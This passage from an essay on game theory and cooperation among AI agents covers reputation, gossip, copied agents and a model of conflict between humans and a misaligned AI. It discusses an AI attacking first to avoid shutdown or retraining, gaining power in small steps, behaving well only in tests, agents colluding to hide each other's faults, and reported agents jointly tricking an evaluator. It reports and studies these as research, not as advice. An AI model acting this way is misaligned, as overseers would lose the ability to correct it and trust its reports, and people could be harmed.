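For the last column, the researchers simulated selection for higher scores, starting with all six models equally common. Without an arrangement, selection removed GPT-4o and almost all of the remaining cooperation. With an arrangement, it removed the models that cooperated least reliably, and cooperation became nearly universal. This is encouraging if users switch to whichever model earns most. But the simulation changed only how common each model was, and didn't include models that learn to exploit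 the others or agents built to do so.

### Why changing partners hurt cooperation

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by about half when models changed partners every round, even though they could see each partner's record. Models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected. These punishments counted as defections on the punishers' own records, so distrust could spread. Cooperation was slightly lower when models saw a fuller record, which should have helped them recognise justified punishments.

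The payoffs may be part of the problem. In Heller and Mohlin's model of strangers who see what both sides did in past meetings, cooperation requires the gain from betrayal to be less than half the harm. In CoopEval's game it is exactly half. But no such condition explains why, with the simpler record, cooperation fell from 54 percent when δ was 0.7 to 41 percent at 0.8 and 32 percent at 0.9. A higher δ means a longer future, which should make a good reputation more valuable.

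### Reputation through gossip

In CoopEval, the software gave every agent accurate records, but agents that belong to different owners may have to rely on what other agents tell them. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied this with a game in which one agent at a time, the donor, decides whether to give up an amount c so that another agent gains a larger amount b. No two agents meet more than once, so the recipient can't repay the donor, but it can post a public message about what the donor did.

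If the game has no known end, gossip makes cooperation an equilibrium when δ is at least c/b. This is the same as the grim-trigger threshold for a fixed partner, which is 1/2 with CoopEval's payoffs. Truthful gossip can therefore replace repeated meetings with the same partner. However, if the agents know which round is the last, backward induction still leads to defection.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models with δ at 0.99. Without gossip, six of them never cooperated, and the other two cooperated 8 and 36 percent of the time. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. When the models knew when the game would end, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as theory predicts, but some of the other models kept cooperating.

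The researchers also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Most models still earned more than the attackers because they checked the messages against their own experience.

These results are much better than those for reputation in CoopEval, perhaps because the messages included a judgement as well as a report, in one of five tones. A judgement can show whether a defection was a betrayal or a fair punishment. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 that had no agreed meaning, cooperation dropped sharply. Even with an agreed meaning, several models cooperated less than with full messages. The two studies also used different games, models and values of δ, so the messages may explain only part of the gap.

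Cooperation can also collapse suddenly when it depends on agents hearing about defections. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a model in which this news spreads through a social network. In experiments, a gradual change in conditions could shrink the largest group able to sustain cooperation from all the agents to none.

### Whether learning leads to the cooperative equilibrium

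Agents that reason about each other might find a cooperative equilibrium without special training. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, March 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, agents in an endlessly repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium.

Each agent in the proof has a list of strategies its partner might be following and updates the probability of each after every round. It then picks one strategy at random, according to these probabilities, and plays the best reply to it. Kang argues that language models behave more like this than like agents that calculate the best reply to all the strategies together, weighted by their probabilities.

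The proof assumes that agents see every move, that the partner's actual strategy is on the list, and that play eventually rules out any listed strategy that would give the agent different prospects from the actual one. Kang also excludes some games, but not the prisoner's dilemma. The assumption about the list is demanding because the partner is learning too, so its full strategy includes how it learns.

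The agents may reach an equilibrium in which both defect. Suppose two agents play CoopEval's game with δ at 0.8, and each thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or always defect. With probability 1/4, both pick grim trigger in the first round. Each then sees the other cooperate, takes this as proof that the other follows grim trigger, and keeps cooperating. Otherwise, at least one agent defects in the first round, and both defect from the second round on. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees stable behaviour, but whether the agents cooperate depends on their initial beliefs.

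Agents that look only one move ahead fare worse. Kang proves that if they predict their partner's next move and respond only to that, they eventually reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is always mutual defection.

### Agents that change their names

Repetition and reputation work only if other agents can recognise a defector later. If an agent can return under a new name after each defection, and the others cooperate with newcomers, it collects 3 points every round in CoopEval's game, while agents that cooperate with each other get 2.

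One remedy is to charge agents a fee for new names. A defector gains T − R now and has to pay the fee with probability δ, so a fee of (T − R)/δ is enough. With a gain of 1 point and δ at 0.8, that is 1.25 points. In game B, the fee would have to be worth only 1.25 days.

The other remedy is to make newcomers earn trust. If everybody defects against an agent for its first two rounds under a new name, an agent that changes names loses an expected 1.44 points, which is more than the 1 point it gains by defecting. But honest newcomers also lose an expected 1.8 of the 5 points they could have gained from cooperation.

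### Agents that owners can copy

Conitzer and Oesterheld note that copying is normal for software. If one owner runs ten copies of an agent, and each copy plays a single game under its own name, every game is in effect a one-shot game, so a record of past betrayals deters nobody.

The record could belong to the owner instead, so that when one copy betrays a partner, all ten copies lose their partners' cooperation. In CoopEval's game, this lowers the δ needed to deter a single betrayal from 1/2 to 1/11. But if the owner has all ten copies defect in the same round, the gain is also ten times larger, and the threshold returns to 1/2. A shared record therefore deters a betrayal by one copy much better than a coordinated betrayal by all ten. Large numbers of copies could also post false gossip, whereas Zhu and colleagues tested only two attackers.

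A record deters an agent only if the agent gives weight to what happens to later instances of itself. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) studied this in October with a simulation in which models earned credits to pay for their own running costs. A model whose balance fell below zero shut down permanently. Each model chose between options with different payoffs for itself and another agent. The other agent was the model's "continuation" in some prompts and a "fork" in others, and both were described as having a duplicate of the model's entire context.

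GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted shutdown if this gave 10,000 credits to its "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork". The model gave more weight to other agents' credits when told that future partners would see its choices, which suggests a reputation system could influence it. GLM 5.3 also became more generous towards less similar agents. Claude Fable 5.1 was already generous to nearly all agents, and making its choices public had little effect.

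This wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, and Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can greatly alter how current models behave. But if one word can change which later instances a model treats as itself, designers shouldn't rely on an agent's concern for its own future. Making the owner bear the consequences is safer, because the owner will still be there after the agent shuts down.

Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that a regulator could also deter cheating by running copies of a trading agent in a simulated market and imposing real fines for any cheating there. An agent that can't tell the simulation from the real market has to treat every decision as a possible test. However, some models already mention that they might be being tested. GLM 5.3 did so in 19 percent of its responses in Perrault and Wilder's basic setting.

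Mediation and contracts depend less on lasting identity. A mediator can carry out its rule for two strangers who will never meet again. A contract can also work between strangers if both agents pay a deposit before they move, because the fine can be taken from the deposit even if the agent that owes it disappears. In CoopEval's game, a deposit of 2 points each would be enough, but the agents would need a third party they both trusted to hold it.

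## Whether the prisoner's dilemma fits conflicts involving advanced AI

The arrangements that help AI agents cooperate depend on something that outlasts a betrayal, such as a court, a mediator or a public record. A war between humans and a powerful AI system might leave no such thing in place. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma and argue that new laws could turn it into a less dangerous game.

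Their AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals humans don't want. It can predict how people will respond to what it does, and its abilities are roughly human-level. It might win a fight against humanity, but it can't count on winning.

Under current law, such a system is its owner's property. The owner gains nothing from computing power the system spends on its own goals, so the owner will want to retrain or replace it. The system can foresee this and has a reason to attack first, which gives humans a reason to attack even sooner. Each side can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals. In each cell below, the first payoff goes to humans.

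| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

These are the payoffs of game A multiplied by 1,000, so attacking is dominant for both sides. Salib and Goldstein base the payoffs on four assumptions: a successful attacker can use resources that the other side would have used, fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, attacking is better than having to defend against an attack, and two attacks destroy more than one.

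They accept that other payoffs would turn the conflict into a stag hunt or a game of chicken. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and both get their worst outcome if neither swerves. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to solve. Its difficulty makes it a good stress test for a policy but doesn't show that a real conflict would have the same payoffs.

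Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A law against deleting AI systems might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans still make the AI work for them but treat it better, which moves x points from their 5,000 to the AI's 0. The AI prefers obeying to fighting if x is more than 1,000, and humans prefer this arrangement to ignoring the AI if x is less than 2,000. In general, x must be larger than fear (P − S) and smaller than greed (T − R), so the law can't work when fear is at least as large as greed. For example, it can't work if a successful attack is worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000. The AI must also trust humans not to repeal the law, even though they lose every point it receives.

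### Replacing one big gamble with many small trades

A contract never to attack would be worthless because no court could punish the winner of a war. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that they and humans can make many trades small enough for courts to enforce. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time.

In their model, each trade earns both sides 3 points. Either side can attack at any time, which ends the game and gives the attacker a total of 5,000 points if the other side was still trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking. The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which peace and war are both equilibria.

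Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade leads to another with probability δ, the expected value of the whole series is only 3/(1 − δ) points. If δ is below 0.9994, this is less than 5,000 points, and no number of trades is enough. Two sides that trade once a day can therefore tolerate at most about a 20 percent chance each year that trade will end for some unrelated reason. For peace to be the safer choice when war and peace seem equally likely, the series must be worth 6,000 points, which requires a δ of 0.9995.

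More frequent trade would make these conditions much easier to meet, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements. But trade also makes both sides richer, so each has more to seize. In the model, the prize for attacking stays at 5,000 however much wealth the trades create.

Its treatment of past earnings also favours peace. In an appendix example with three rounds, each trade earns 4 points and a successful attack leaves the attacker with a total of 10. Three trades earn 12, so peace is an equilibrium even though both sides know which round is the last. Peace holds only because an attacker loses everything it earned earlier. If it could keep those earnings, attacking in the third round would add 10 points instead of 4, and backward induction would lead both sides to attack in the first round. The case for peace therefore depends on there being no known last round, as Salib and Goldstein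 acknowledge in a note to their main model.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they concern groups of people, who never face a partner that might quickly learn to do without them.

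### When one defection ends the game

Suppose that a successful defection removes the partner for good and leaves the defector with W points in every later round. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth T now plus δW/(1 − δ) later. Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good when

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δW

If W equals P, this is the grim-trigger condition. The table shows the δ needed to deter a decisive defection in game A, where steady cooperation earns 3 points a round.

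| Winner's payoff in each later round (W) | Continuation probability δ needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 (the same as mutual defection) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | no level is enough |

If W is at least R, the defector gains T − R immediately and loses nothing afterwards, so repetition can't deter the betrayal. If W is greater than R, a longer future increases the gain.

Even the tiny temptation in game B can be impossible to deter. Suppose Tanya's testimony would put Cinque in prison for good, and she would then commit her later crimes alone. Nobody could testify against her, so she would serve only one day per arrest, for possessing a gun, the same as if both had kept silent. W then equals R, so testifying saves her a day now and does not lengthen her later sentences.

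In Salib and Goldstein's model, the attacker takes a single prize and earns nothing afterwards, so W is 0. This assumption favors cooperation, because a victorious AI system could go on using the power stations and computers it had seized. W is less than R only if trading with living humans is worth more to the AI than the resources they use.

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could remain worth trading with for a long time because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better than people at every task, it might gain by paying them to maintain its servers while it used its computing power for something more valuable. They accept that this argument would fail if the AI's scarcest resource were something humans need to survive, such as energy. It would also fail if the AI became so powerful that it could win a conflict with almost no losses and do everything it wanted without help.

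Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could lower W directly by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced computer chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt humans. The law could also forbid AI systems to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and fine them heavily for violations. Fines can deter an AI only if it owns something, so Salib and Goldstein see property rights as the basis for such rules.

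An expected shift in power can cause a war before either side is strong enough to win easily. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war between humans and an AI destroys 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. War is therefore worth 40 percent of the total to each, and both prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. But suppose humans expect the AI's chance of winning to rise to 90 percent. War would then be worth 72 percent to the AI, so humans could hope for at most 28 percent from a later agreement. They would do better to fight now, unless peace would make the total grow enough. If trade doubled the total, 28 percent of it would be worth more than 40 percent of the original.

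### More than two players and two moves

"Humans" and "AI" may not act as single players. Salib and Goldstein reply that theorists often treat whole countries as single players, and that many copies of one AI system could act together if they had the same goals. Treating the AI as a single player is easier to accept than treating humans as one. A company that shuts down a misaligned system gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system will fight back. Shutting it down can therefore be the company's best move even when peace would be better for humanity.

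Keeping the peace is also harder when many people can break it. If each of 20 companies has a 95 percent chance of leaving its AI system alone, the chance that all 20 do is only 36 percent. But having several AI systems with different goals could make war less likely, since an AI system that attacked would risk that the others might side with humans.

The choice between attacking and ignoring is also too narrow. Salib and Goldstein define attacks as total because a partial attack leaves the opponent able to strike back. But a company can restrict an AI system without shutting it down, and the system can bargain, find allies or make itself hard to replace. The usual thresholds for deterring betrayal may then apply to each small step, and an AI could use salami tactics, gaining power through steps that are each too small to provoke a war.

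An AI system's dependence on people can change the game even if the law stays the same. Suppose the system needs people to run its power supply, so a successful attack would earn it 2,500 points instead of 5,000. Peace earns it 3,000, so it would no longer gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. If robots later took over the work, attacking would again earn more than peace. The prisoner's dilemma might therefore describe one stage of the relationship between humans and AI but not another.

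### Sorting AI risks into games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of AI risks. The researchers took 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository and had the language model GPT-5.1 pick out those in which several parties must respond to each other's choices. GPT-5.1 picked 604, matched each with every game that could plausibly describe it, about three on average, and wrote a scenario for each match. The researchers discarded the weaker scenarios and gave the remaining 1,535 to 15 language models. The last column shows how often the models' choices gave the best combined result.

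| Game | The players' problem | Scenarios | Best combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defecting is dominant | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | each wants the other to give way, but disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | cooperating is best only if the other player cooperates | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | both must choose the same option | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | both want to match but prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
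| No conflict | the same outcome is best for both | 28 | 100% |

Just under a third of the scenarios are prisoner's dilemmas. This share is a poor estimate of how common the game is among real risks, because one risk could produce three scenarios with different payoffs. In one of these dilemmas, a defence minister decides whether to honour a limit on autonomous weapons. If the minister feared an arms race more than falling behind a rival, the same decision would be a game of chicken. The scenarios show more reliably that a description of a risk seldom determines which game it is. For over 60 percent of the original entries, GPT-5.1 found no interaction of this kind.

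Overall, the models failed to choose the best combined result in 39 percent of cases. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91 percent of the time on average.

Cobben and colleagues also tested whether five changes to the prompts could improve the choices of six models, which started with an average success rate of 62 percent. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each player raised the rate by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. Contracts and messages between the players made crashes, in which neither side gave way, more common in the game of chicken, from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and to 26 percent with messages.

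The structure of the game can explain this failure. In a prisoner's dilemma, learning that the other player will cooperate doesn't change the best move, but in chicken, learning that the other player will swerve gives a player a reason to drive straight. If both players expect the other to swerve, they crash. Mistaking chicken for a prisoner's dilemma could therefore lead people to choose a remedy that makes the conflict worse.

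### Why more tests of the same game may tell little

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives four reasons to doubt that tests like these predict how deployed AI agents will behave. Simple games leave out too much of the real world, while complicated ones make it hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Language models also respond strongly to wording, and they have probably read about the famous games during training. Cobben and colleagues' results differed with and without stories, which supports this objection.

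The third reason is that an agent may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, which could give false reassurance about later agents. This now seems less of a problem in simple games, since the newer models in de Melo and colleagues' harmony game never missed the higher payoff.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model read the written reasoning of ten models, and it found signs in only 0.34 percent of cases that they had noticed the test and adjusted their behaviour. This is reassuring, but a model could notice a test without writing about it. Decisive attacks pose a more basic problem, because an AI system that intended to attack only when it could win would cooperate in every test where it couldn't, even if it didn't know it was being tested.

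The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying individually the properties that lead agents to cooperate or defect. Researchers would learn how each property affects interactions between agents, then measure how strongly a particular agent has it. For example, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues found that language models used shared resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The proposal distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do, because an agent that can deceive others may rarely do so.

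Several properties on the foundation's list correspond to quantities in the theory of the game, including how much an agent discounts the future (δ) and how much it will sacrifice to help others. An agent that would give up 2 points so that another gains 3 should cooperate with a cooperator in game A. Researchers could measure this willingness in many unrelated tasks and then use the game only to check the prediction. The foundation supports using simulations this way.

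This approach is more likely to show why an agent cooperates, but researchers might leave out an important property. They might also find that a property changes with the wording, as Grok's cooperation did when only the units of payoff changed. The foundation also warns that current models get their propensities mainly from training to be helpful and harmless. Agents trained for other purposes may behave very differently.

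### When cooperation harms somebody else

Mutual cooperation is good for the two players, but the payoff table leaves out everyone else. Tanya and Cinque robbed a bank, and the prosecutor created their dilemma to stop them from cooperating.

Two shops that keep their prices high also cooperate at other people's expense. Suppose their profits are the payoffs of game A and high prices leave customers 5 points worse off than low prices. If both shops keep prices high, their combined profit rises from 2 points to 6, but the shops and customers together lose 1 point. Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms learned to collude in this way.

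The conditions that help agents cooperate, such as a long future together, also help AI systems keep quiet about each other's faults when they should report them. In game A with δ at 0.9, the threat of permanent retaliation can keep two agents silent unless the payoff for reporting the other, usually 5 points, exceeds 21. If they never meet again, any payoff above the 3 points for mutual silence would tempt a selfish agent to report.

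Developers could also use decisive defection to their advantage. If one agent's report permanently removes the other, and the reporting agent goes on earning at least R a round, then W is at least R and the agents can't sustain their silence at any value of δ.

This works only if the agents are selfish. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for the others. Agents that make such sacrifices for each other may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, and a reward for reporting might not tempt them.
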